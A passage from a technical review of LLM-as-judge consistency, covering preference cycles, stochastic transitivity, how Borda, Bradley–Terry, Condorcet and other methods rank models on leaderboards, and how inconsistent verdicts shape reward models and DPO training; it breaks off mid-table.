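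Asking the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between repeated runs (0.992), but its agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was the third lowest of the 21 judges (0.289, corrected for chance). The runs used temperature zero, so high agreement between them is unsurprising. Qwen 3 8B would have failed an order-swap test, though, because it chose the answer in the same position in about 69% of its comparisons on MT-Bench.

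Reliability statistics from educational testing can also mislead. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a common statistic that measures how closely the items on a test agree with each other, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although the judge got 4.7% of the items wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Cycle rates have a similar problem because they also depend on how close the answers are in quality.

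### What a cycle proves

Suppose the answers to a prompt have one true order, possibly with ties. Then at most two of the verdicts "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true, so a judge that gives all three has made at least one mistake.

The same reasoning applies to any number of verdicts. Let E be the number of verdicts that disagree with the true order, and let R be the smallest number that would have to change for all the verdicts to fit a single order. Correcting the E wrong verdicts would make every verdict fit the true order, so R ≤ E.

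Feng and colleagues use this argument to interpret the order-violation score in their Sage test, the average of R over the questions. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score of 4.08 on the hard set means that, on average, at least 13.6% of its 30 verdicts per question were wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a score of 8.87, the figure is at least 29.6%.

Cycles that have no pair of answers in common each require a separate wrong verdict, so counting them gives a minimum number of wrong verdicts. Counting all the cycles doesn't, because one wrong verdict can create several.

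The bound can be far below the actual number of wrong verdicts. A judge that reverses the true order has R = 0, although every verdict is wrong. If a judge never declares a tie, R can't exceed half the verdicts, because each verdict fits either a given ranking or its reverse.

The bound also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, because reversing any one of the three verdicts in a cycle produces a ranking. Gupta and Kumar tested whether choosing the ranking that requires the fewest changes to a judge's preferences improves on ranking by win rate. They used both methods to rank eight summarisation systems by coherence and compared the results with human ratings. Of the 28 pairs of systems, the fewest-changes method put one more in the human order than win rates did for Llama 3.1 70B, one fewer for GPT-4o-mini, and the same number for the other two judges.

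A judge with a low cycle rate can still disagree with people. Only 4.1% of Mistral Small 3.1's triples formed a cycle, but its ranking agreed with the human one on just 15 of the 28 pairs, about what chance would produce. Noise in the human ratings probably isn't the main reason, because the other three judges agreed with the human ranking on 22 to 24 pairs.

Repeating the comparisons can correct mistakes that are due to chance, but it can't remove every mistake if the judge's choice probabilities violate WST.

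### Do more consistent judges make fewer errors?

Feng and colleagues compared 13 judges' results on Sage with their error rates on two benchmarks with known answers, RewardBench 2 and the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficial appeal.

| Sage measure | Rank correlation with errors on LLMBar | Rank correlation with errors on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Order-swap rate | 0.80 | 0.89 |
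| Order-violation score | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The two rows are almost the same evidence, because order swaps make up nearly all of the order-violation score.

Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which could explain much of the correlation. If consistency and accuracy each had a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and no other connection to each other, the correlation between them would still be about 0.81. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only 13 judges. An observed correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.94.

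The results suggest that Sage can roughly separate strong judges from weak ones without human labels. They don't show that it can choose between two judges of similar ability, or that making a judge more consistent would make it more accurate.

Brocai and Becker found a weaker relationship when they tested six small models on school texts and student essays. For each of the 12 combinations of judge and data set, they measured how well the judge's overall ranking matched the human one. The p-values below are adjusted for testing five measures.

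| Measure | Rank correlation with ranking accuracy | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Same verdict in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Same verdict in both orders, most distant quarter of pairs | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Share of triples that fit no ranking | −0.61 | 0.17 |

Their explanation is that mistakes on close pairs have little effect on a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by the difference between the two scores, which is nearly zero for close pairs. Gemma-3-4B was far less consistent than GPT-5.4-nano when the school texts swapped places, but the two models' rankings correlated about equally with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69.

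These results don't rule out a moderate link between transitivity and accuracy. The 12 combinations come from only six models, and the −0.61 correlation would have had a p-value of about 0.04 before the adjustment. Consistency on distant pairs looks like the best guide to accuracy, but an evaluator needs human ratings to know which pairs are distant, and could use those ratings to measure accuracy directly.

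### Agreement with other judges

Human judges also contradict each other. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to a sample of 50 Sage questions. The students' order-swap rate was 0.145 on easy items and 0.332 on hard ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro's rates on the full sets were 0.072 and 0.250. Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard.

These figures don't show how consistent each student was. The researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that no one would remember an earlier verdict. Two students with stable but different tastes would therefore look like one inconsistent judge. The equivalent test for AI judges would show one order to Gemini-2.5-Pro and the other to GPT-5-Chat.

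The students' order-violation score on the hard items was 6.52. Order swaps account for 15 × 0.332 = 4.98 of this, or 76%, compared with at least 89% for every AI judge. Combining several people's verdicts can create cycles even if each person's verdicts are transitive, which may explain the additional contradictions. The results show that one person's verdict is a poor substitute for the truth on hard pairs.

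A panel of AI judges can agree and still be wrong if its members make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If all ten were equally accurate, averaging their verdicts would reduce random error only about as much as averaging those of 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

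Mukherjee and colleagues found the same problem in their tests in Indian languages. The five AI judges agreed poorly with people on whether an answer's language was acceptable, but they agreed with each other as much as people agreed among themselves.

### When a violation is reasonable

A cycle proves that the judge made a mistake only if the answers have a true order. They may not have one if quality has several parts and there is no fixed rule for weighing them against each other.

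Suppose answer A is more accurate and answer B is clearer, and neither is better overall. Correcting a small error in A produces a slightly better answer, A′, which may still be neither better nor worse than B. If a judge calls such pairs ties, then A ties with B, B ties with A′, and A′ beats A. No ranking fits these verdicts, but the judge had to use "tie" for both "equally good" and "not comparable". Similarly, if a judge forms a cycle by choosing whichever answer wins on at least two of three criteria, none of its verdicts is clearly wrong unless someone has specified how much each criterion counts.

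Menu effects can also be reasonable. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's goals, values or norms. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss two of Sen's examples:

- A guest takes a pear when a fruit tray has only one apple, but would take an apple if there were two, because it is rude to take the last one.
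- A woman accepts a man's invitation to coffee. When he adds that she could smoke marijuana with him instead, she goes home.

In the first example, the guest follows a rule that refers to the menu itself. In the second, the new option gives the woman information about the man. Both break a standard consistency condition, under which adding an option should not reverse a choice between two existing ones.

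An AI judge can learn from a menu in the same way. Suppose it prefers answer A, which gives a precise dose for a medicine, to the vaguer answer B. Answer C is poor overall but points out that the dose in A is dangerous. When all three are on the menu, the judge picks B. This violates IIA, and also regularity if adding C raises the probability that the judge picks B, but C provides a good reason to switch.

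One response to Sen is to describe the options more fully. If "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options, the guest's choices are consistent. Bossert and Suzumura (2008) took a related approach in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, using a consistency test that leaves out any option a social norm forbids. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms when they want something enough. They also argue that such solutions support Sen's point, because choosing the right description requires knowing what the person cares about. If every description included the whole menu, no choices could count as inconsistent.

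### When the judge has one criterion

Someone evaluating an AI judge often knows the goal, because the prompt states it. If the prompt asks only which text is easier to read, and the texts have a true order of readability, then a cycle in the judge's preferences contains a mistake, and other criteria can't justify it. A cycle is easier to defend when the prompt asks which answer is "better overall", because that doesn't say how to weigh the criteria.

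Even when a judge is given a single criterion, the other options on the menu can contain information that justifies a change in preference. In the medicine example, C would matter even if the prompt asked only about accuracy. The judge's change of mind was reasonable, but it also revealed that its original preference for A over B was wrong. Hiding C to make the judge consistent would preserve that mistake.

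A menu effect may occur because option C reveals a fact relevant to choosing between A and B. An evaluator can test this by stating that fact in the prompt for both menus, with and without C. If the choice between A and B still depends on whether C is present, the fact doesn't fully explain the effect.

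## When can win rates be combined into one ranking?

An evaluator can always sort models by average win rate. How much the order means depends on which transitivity conditions the win rates satisfy.

| If the win rates satisfy | Then |
|---|---|
| WST | some order agrees with every head-to-head result |
| SST | the Borda order (models sorted by average win rate) is that order, and no choice of baseline contradicts it |
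| The product rule | Bradley–Terry scores also predict the odds between models that the judge has never compared |

Most problems occur between the first two rows. A judge's verdicts can contain no cycles and still produce different rankings depending on how the evaluator combines them.

### Two candidates for first place

Suppose a judge produces these win rates for three models. Each row shows how often that model wins.

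| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.01 | | 0.25 |

WST holds because the order A, B, C agrees with all three results. A is the Condorcet winner, the model that beats every other head to head. But B has by far the highest average win rate, so the Borda order is B, A, C. The two orders differ even though moderate transitivity also holds, since A's 0.51 win rate against C is as large as the smaller of 0.51 and 0.99. SST fails because it would require A to beat C at least 99% of the time.

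An ordinary judge could produce win rates like these. B and C could be the new and old versions of one model, which are easy to tell apart, while A's answers are so different that the judge has trouble comparing them with either version's. This is the bicycle and pony example with more extreme numbers.

Which model should come first depends on the purpose of the ranking. C's results are irrelevant to a user choosing between A and B. Removing C from the test lowers B's average to 0.49 and puts A first, so the Borda order of two models can depend on which others are in the pool. But A's lead over B is tiny. Detecting it at the usual 5% level with 80% probability would take about 19,600 independent comparisons, while comparing A and B with C 20 times each would show that B does far better against C than A does.

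### Why SST removes the conflict

SST has an equivalent definition that makes its value for rankings clearer. If A ranks at least as high as B, A must do at least as well as B against every third model C. *To stay discovered* (2018), a paper on tournament scores, calls the equivalence well known but includes a proof because its authors could find none in print. One direction is short:

- If C ranks below B, SST makes p_AC at least as large as p_BC directly.
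- If C ranks between A and B, p_AC is at least 1/2 and p_BC is at most 1/2.
- If C ranks above A, SST makes p_CB at least as large as p_CA, so B does no better against C than A does.

A therefore does at least as well as B against every opponent, and its average can't be lower. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, use this argument to show that average win rates recover the underlying order under SST. (They call sorting by total wins the Copeland method, a name that other authors use for a different rule described below.)

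The same argument covers baselines. Under SST, two models may tie against a particular baseline, but they can't appear in the wrong order. Conversely, if every baseline supports one common order, SST holds. The three models in the example violate SST, and each baseline gives a different ranking when the baseline itself gets a score of 0.5:

- Against C, B scores 0.99 and A scores 0.51, so the order is B, A, C.
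- Against B, A scores 0.51 and C scores 0.01, so the order is A, B, C.
- Against A, both B and C score 0.49, so A comes first and the others tie.

Shah and Wainwright also showed that counting wins reliably recovers the Borda order when the gaps between neighbouring averages are large enough for the amount of data, whatever the choice probabilities are. No other method can reliably recover the order when the gaps are smaller by more than a constant factor, even if the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. This guarantee is for the Borda order, so with the win rates above, more data would only make B's first place more certain.

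### Why Bradley–Terry scores give the Borda order

Leaderboards often fit Bradley–Terry scores instead of averaging win rates. When the judge compares every pair equally often, both methods rank the models in the same order, even if the Bradley–Terry assumptions are wrong.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. At the best scores, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each score is zero. With equal numbers of comparisons, this gives for each model i

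Σ p_ij = Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)),

where both sums run over its opponents j. The left side adds up the model's observed win rates and the right side its fitted ones. The fitted scores therefore reproduce every model's average win rate exactly, although they may get individual pairs wrong. In the fitted model, a higher score means a higher chance of winning against every opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the averages.

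*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result and applies it to sports teams. If a team wins every game, its best-fitting score is infinite, so the usual scores don't exist. The paper therefore ranks teams by the share of games that the fitted probabilities predict they would win in a full tournament.

For the three models above, the fitted scores put B 0.69 above A and A 0.78 above C.

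| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| A over C | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The fitted averages are still 0.74, 0.51 and 0.25, but the scores imply that B beats A two-thirds of the time, although the judge slightly prefers A. Predictions from a single baseline can be even further off. If the evaluator had compared A and B only with C, the product rule would have given B odds of about 95 to 1 over A.

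When some pairs have more comparisons than others, the Bradley–Terry order depends on the schedule as well as on the judge. In the example, comparing A with B more than 24 times as often as the other pairs would move A into first place, even if the judge's preferences stayed the same. Uneven schedules also distort average win rates, because a model that faces weaker opponents will win more often.

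Another way to calculate Bradley–Terry scores can produce a different ranking from the Borda order, even with equal numbers of comparisons. It uses a random walk between models that is more likely to move to those that often beat the current one, and ranks each model by how much time the walk spends there. In the three-model example, it also puts B first. But *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that this method can rank two models in the opposite order to their average win rates, even when those rates clearly differ. With more models, a smaller departure from the product rule is enough to cause such a reversal.

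### Putting the Condorcet winner first

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, object to Elo, a rating system closely related to Bradley–Terry, because it may not rank the Condorcet winner first. They prefer the Kemeny–Young ranking, the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. With 100 comparisons per pair, the order A, B, C contradicts 99 of the verdicts in the example and B, A, C contradicts 101, so the Kemeny–Young ranking puts A first.

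Finding this order exactly takes too long when there are many models, so Lanctot and colleagues approximate it with ratings θ. Each verdict adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^((θ_winner − θ_loser)/τ)),

where τ controls how sharply the penalty changes. The penalty is near 0 when the ratings clearly agree with the verdict and near 1 when they clearly disagree, so the total approximates the number of contradicted verdicts. The Bradley–Terry penalty has no such limit. A rating system that minimises it will accept many small errors to avoid one confident mistake, which is why B's 99% against C outweighs A's two narrow wins.

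Lanctot and colleagues prove that their method gives the highest rating to the Condorcet winner if there is one. In tests on 865 sets of votes, its ranking disagreed with the exact Kemeny–Young ranking on an average of 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the group of data sets. The method is useful if the evaluator wants majorities to decide the ranking, but it gives no reason to prefer majority rule.

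### How much the baseline matters

Xu and colleagues measured how the choice of baseline affects real rankings. GPT-4-Turbo judged 20 models on AlpacaEval, and the researchers ranked them 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in a given pair of lists.

Xu and colleagues attribute this instability to non-transitivity, but they found no strict cycles in the 20 models' win rates. The relevant failure is of strong stochastic transitivity (SST), under which changing the baseline could not reverse the order of two models. Some of the observed violations may also be sampling error among models of nearly equal strength. Counting exact ranks exaggerates the instability, because moving one model from last to first changes every other model's rank.

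In a larger experiment, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, 2026) had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. They measured how well the ranking from comparing models only with a single baseline matched the ranking from all the comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation averaged 0.901 across baselines, which means about 11 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order from the full ranking. The best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, reversed about 5 pairs, and the worst, o3, reversed about 21.

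The strongest and weakest models were the worst baselines. DeepSeek-V3 preferred o3, the strongest model in the set, to every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. A prompt on which every model loses provides little information about which of them is better. For a typical pair of models, the verdicts against o3 differed on 45% of prompts, compared with 61% for o3 Mini. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, detecting this with 80% probability takes 617 such prompts. Getting that many would require about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the baseline and 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the benchmark contains.

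Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that choosing a baseline matters about as much as choosing a judge. The correlation with human rankings was 0.18 higher for the best judge than for the worst, and 0.18 to 0.31 higher for the best baseline than for the worst, depending on the judge. This comparison favours their conclusion, because the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more options, and there were 22 baselines but only five judges. An evaluator also can't know in advance which baseline will produce the ranking that correlates best with human rankings.

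Their practical advice is still sound. With three models or fewer, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than testing each model against an outside baseline. With more than three, an evaluator who only needs to answer specific questions should compare the relevant models directly. If a full leaderboard needs a baseline, a model from the middle of the range is the safest choice, and a trial with ten prompts was enough to identify the worst baselines.

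### All-play-all tournaments

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to drop the baseline and compare every model with every other. They ranked the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They then compared this ranking and AlpacaEval's own, which uses GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline, with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The table includes results with and without length control, which statistically adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

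| Ranking | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| All-play-all | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, length control | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| All-play-all, length control | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The last column is calculated from the Kendall correlation. The tournament corrected four or five pairs, while length control corrected 17 or 18, so the judge's bias was a much bigger problem here than using a baseline instead of a tournament.

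The Bradley–Terry model didn't contribute to the improvement either. The judge compared every pair equally often, so sorting by average win rate would have given the same order. Keeping the judge's probabilities, instead of turning each one into a win or a loss, corrected about two more pairs.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that a tournament may help less in other settings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from the full set of comparisons had a Kendall correlation of 0.495 with the human ranking, while rankings from the 22 individual baselines averaged 0.480. Several of those baselines did better than the full set, and the best reached 0.581.

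A tournament is expensive because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a cheaper version called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM, which adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. The new model plays a randomly chosen model that already has a rank, on every instruction.
2. The method refits the Bradley–Terry scores.
3. The new model plays whichever remaining opponent has the score closest to its own, and the method refits the scores again.
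4. This continues until the new model has played about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

For 20 models, this takes 65 pairings instead of 190. The resulting ranking agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full tournament's ranking did, and better than the one from the fixed baseline.

SWIM relies more on the product rule than a full tournament does, because it has to infer the results of missing pairings from the scores. Suppose A and C from the earlier example have already played each other and B joins. With only two ranked models, B plays one opponent. If B randomly draws C, B takes first place. If B draws A, B ends up level with C, although the judge prefers B to C 99% of the time. Larger leaderboards make such extreme errors less likely, since each model plays more opponents.

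### When related models break the product rule

Bakshi and colleagues measured how badly real votes violate the product rule, using 1.8 million votes by people on 129 models in Chatbot Arena. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry model, so that

log-odds of i over j = k × (s_i − s_j).

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means that votes between the two models are more one-sided than their scores predict.

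| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. Some pairs differ by more than this. Under the usual scores, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

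The effect seems real, but its size depends on how the researchers treat ties. These multipliers exclude ties, and related models tie more often than unrelated ones. When Bakshi and colleagues counted each tie as half a win, as Arena does, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.19. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave a multiplier of 1.24 without ties, with a much wider margin of error.

Correcting for these multipliers hardly changed the leaderboard. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.9999, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so those votes largely determined the scores. A multiplier also changes the size of a lead without reversing it, so the model with the higher score still wins more often.

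Rankings from a single baseline are more vulnerable. Suppose the new version of a model scores 0.5 above the old version, and an outside model scores 0.1 above the new version. The outside model beats the new version 52% of the time. But it beats the old version 65% of the time, while the new version beats the old one 66% of the time because votes between versions of the same model are more one-sided. A ranking that uses the old version as its baseline would therefore place the new version above the outside model. This is a mild form of the conflict in the three-model example.

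To measure how much a new version of a model improves on the old one, a lab should compare the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models stayed about 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes were used. The votes came from people, so the multipliers may differ for AI judges. However, the same researchers' experiment with menus of three answers found that near-copies affect some AI judges too.

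### What to do when cycles remain

If the win rates form a cycle, the evaluator has to decide which head-to-head results to override.

- The Copeland score, as *Joint Consistency* (2026) defines it, is the number of opponents a model beats minus the number it loses to. It ignores the size of each win.
- Schulze's method looks for chains of wins from one model to another and rates each chain by its weakest link. A ranks above B if the best chain from A to B is stronger than the best chain back.
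- The fewest-reversals method is the Kemeny–Young ranking described above.
- The tied-group method treats all the models in a cycle as equal.

If A's win rate against C in the three-model example falls from 0.51 to 0.48, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. These methods handle this cycle differently.

| Method | A over C is 0.51 | A over C is 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate or Bradley–Terry | B, A, C | B, A, C |
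| Copeland | A, B, C | all tied |
| Schulze | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Fewest reversals | A, B, C | B, C, A |
| Tied groups | A, B, C | all tied |

A change of three percentage points moves A from first place to last under Schulze's method and the fewest-reversals method, but leaves the Borda order unchanged. Methods that respect majorities therefore need enough data to establish which side has the majority in close comparisons, or sampling error will cause large changes in rank.

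Gupta and Kumar found no consistent benefit from the first three methods. On their eight summarisation systems, Schulze's method agreed with human ratings exactly as often as fewest reversals did, and neither reliably beat average win rates. Copeland and Bradley–Terry matched average win rates for all four judges. For Bradley–Terry this was inevitable, because the judges compared every pair equally often. Gupta and Kumar explain that cycles were too rare for repairs to make much difference, so their study provides little evidence about judges with many cycles.

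### Filtering out inconsistent prompts

In June 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed removing prompts with many cycles before calculating a ranking. They had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, then had a judge compare 20 models' answers to every version. For each version, they counted the cycles of three and four models, including those with ties. They then kept the half of the prompts in each category that had the fewest cycles and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the remaining verdicts.

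With GPT-5 as the judge, filtering reduced the average distance to Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.068 to 0.056, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed. With M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained for judging, the distance fell from 0.083 to 0.070. But nearly all of GPT-5's improvement came from extraction and writing, and the ranking for humanities got worse, from 0.044 to 0.061.

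The filter may help mainly by selecting certain questions, since it can keep all five versions of one question and none of another. When Huang and colleagues kept at most two versions of each question, GPT-5's average distance was 0.070, slightly worse than with no filtering. M-Prometheus-14B's distance still improved, to 0.076. A question may have few cycles simply because the models differ clearly on it, and dropping the other questions changes what the leaderboard measures. Filtering also doesn't reliably remove cycles that come from averaging over prompts.

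### Reporting a tied group

Treating groups of items as tied avoids imposing an order that the verdicts don't support, but it can discard too much information. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) tested this approach on a car assistant that had to decide which of 40 objects, such as an umbrella or a laptop, mattered most in each of 23 situations. A language model compared every pair of objects in both orders. The researchers then grouped the objects into strongly connected components, as ELSPR does, and treated each group as tied.

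With GPT-4, the 40 objects merged into about two groups on average, while the hypothetical user whose preferences served as the standard had between three and four. A simpler method, which gave each object one point for a win and half a point for a tie, produced about 24 groups and preserved 85% of the user's strict preferences, compared with 14% for the tied groups.

Tied groups did better when the researchers also penalised distinctions that the user didn't make. They gave one penalty point for each reversed preference and half a point for each false tie or false distinction. GPT-4's tied groups averaged 171 penalty points, compared with 242 for the simpler method. The user was indifferent between many of the objects, which favours any method that produces large groups. Karnysheva and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method according to whether false distinctions matter. Since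 one unexpected win can merge a whole leaderboard into a single group, an evaluator should first check that the win isn't just sampling error.

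## What does a reward model learn from inconsistent preferences?

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it has to resolve contradictions in the verdicts it learns from. How it resolves them depends on which answers and pairs are in the training data, and an unlucky selection can teach it the opposite of the judge's preference. In a simulation, adding a third option to the data reversed the trained model's choice between the first two. We have much less evidence that the cycles of real AI judges do noticeable harm, because the experiments so far do not isolate their effect.

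### From verdicts to rewards

To train a model on a judge's verdicts, a developer first collects two or more answers to each prompt. The judge compares them, and each verdict becomes a training example with a prompt, a winner w and a loser l. If the judge gives scores instead, the developer can pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

The reward model r is usually a language model altered to output a number. Training adjusts it to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all the examples:

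loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(w) − r(l)))].

The expression in brackets is the Bradley–Terry probability of the judge's verdict. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.693 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the judge's preferred response has a reward 2 higher than the other's, and 2.13 if its reward is 2 lower.

Reinforcement learning then trains the model that writes the answers, called the policy, to earn high rewards. To stop the policy from changing too much, the usual objective subtracts a penalty:

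average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this training, and KL measures how far apart their probabilities are. A small β allows large changes.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the same verdicts without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy gives each answer y the probability

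π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. DPO therefore replaces r(y) with h(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] in the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly.

Standard training turns comparisons into individual rewards, then relies on the reward model to score new answers correctly. DPO avoids the second step but keeps the first, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Each answer still has a single number, h(y), so DPO cannot represent a preference cycle either.

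### A cycle of two-thirds preferences

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show why no reward can fit such preferences. Fitting each preference requires a reward difference of log 2, so the three differences would add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But reward differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

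If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the reward model minimizes its loss by giving all three answers the same reward. It then predicts 1/2 for every pair, with a loss of 0.693. A model that predicted the true probabilities would still have a loss of 0.637, because the judge's verdicts are partly random. The cycle therefore adds only 0.057 to the loss, which would be hard to notice in a data set with few cycles.

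Now suppose the data contain no comparisons between C and A. A's reward exceeds B's by log 2 and B's exceeds C's by log 2, so A's exceeds C's by 2 log 2. The model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.8, although the judge prefers A to C only a third of the time.

| Comparisons of C and A | Reward order | Predicted chance that A beats C | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as for the other pairs | all equal | 0.50 | 0.693 |
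| Half as many | A, B, C | 0.58 | 0.688 |
| None | A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.637 |

The training loss is lowest in the case where the prediction is worst, because the data no longer contain the verdicts that contradict that prediction. On the missing pair, the loss would be 1.147, much higher than the loss for a coin flip. Leaving out a different pair would change which answer ranks first. Without comparisons of A and B, the order is B, C, A, and without comparisons of B and C, it is C, A, B.

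Training can greatly magnify these differences. With β = 0.1 and no comparisons of C and A, the ideal DPO policy would multiply the ratio of A's probability to C's by 4^10, or about a million. Actual training would probably stop far short of this, but it would still push the policy towards A, even though the judge prefers C to A.

Dong and colleagues also argue that a reward model can fit worse when it represents the answers in more detail. They attribute part of the extra loss to failing to distinguish different answers, and the rest to preferences that no single score can fit. More detail reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles.

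In the balanced example, a model that can't distinguish A from C has an extra loss of 0.057, all of the first kind, while a model that can distinguish all three has the same extra loss, all of the second kind. In general, more detail can't raise the lowest achievable loss, since the reward doesn't have to depend on it. In the experiments, the total extra loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, but probably for another reason, such as the difficulty of fitting a complex model to limited data.

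### Rewards follow average win rates

The equal rewards in the balanced example follow from a more general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the Borda order, by their average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a reward model that can give each answer any value, and a small penalty on large rewards, which keeps rewards finite even if one answer always wins.

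The same relationship holds for leaderboards when every pair is compared equally often, but a leaderboard shows the whole order, while reinforcement learning looks for the top-ranked answer. If the Borda winner isn't the Condorcet winner, training favours an answer that loses to another in a direct comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues focused mainly on what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a verdict but isn't in the reward model's input. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training then leads the chatbot to omit information that matters a great deal to a minority, because each comparison records only which answer won, not by how much.

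An AI judge's shifting criteria are also hidden context. Suppose a judge decides on style 80% of the time and on accuracy 20% of the time. If A is slightly better written than B but contains a dangerous error, A wins 80% of the comparisons between them, and the reward model gives A the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can recover average quality from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

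The researchers also measured the effect of mixing criteria in real data. In HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, half of the verdicts are about which answer is more helpful and half about which is less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

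| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness verdicts | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness verdicts | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was nearly as good at judging helpfulness as the first model, but it preferred the harmful answer far more often than the second model did. Inconsistent verdicts measurably harmed the reward model here, although the verdicts came from people and the test didn't involve cycles. The test also doesn't confirm the Borda result, because most ways of combining the two criteria would produce a model somewhere between the first two.

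The theorem only roughly describes real training. HH-RLHF has two answers per prompt, so no answer has a meaningful average win rate. The reward model has to learn which features of an answer tend to win from comparisons across many prompts.

### An extra option can reverse the choice

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested the Borda prediction by training a policy. They simulated five voters choosing a favourite colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. The table shows the share of voters who prefer each colour to each of the others.

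| | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
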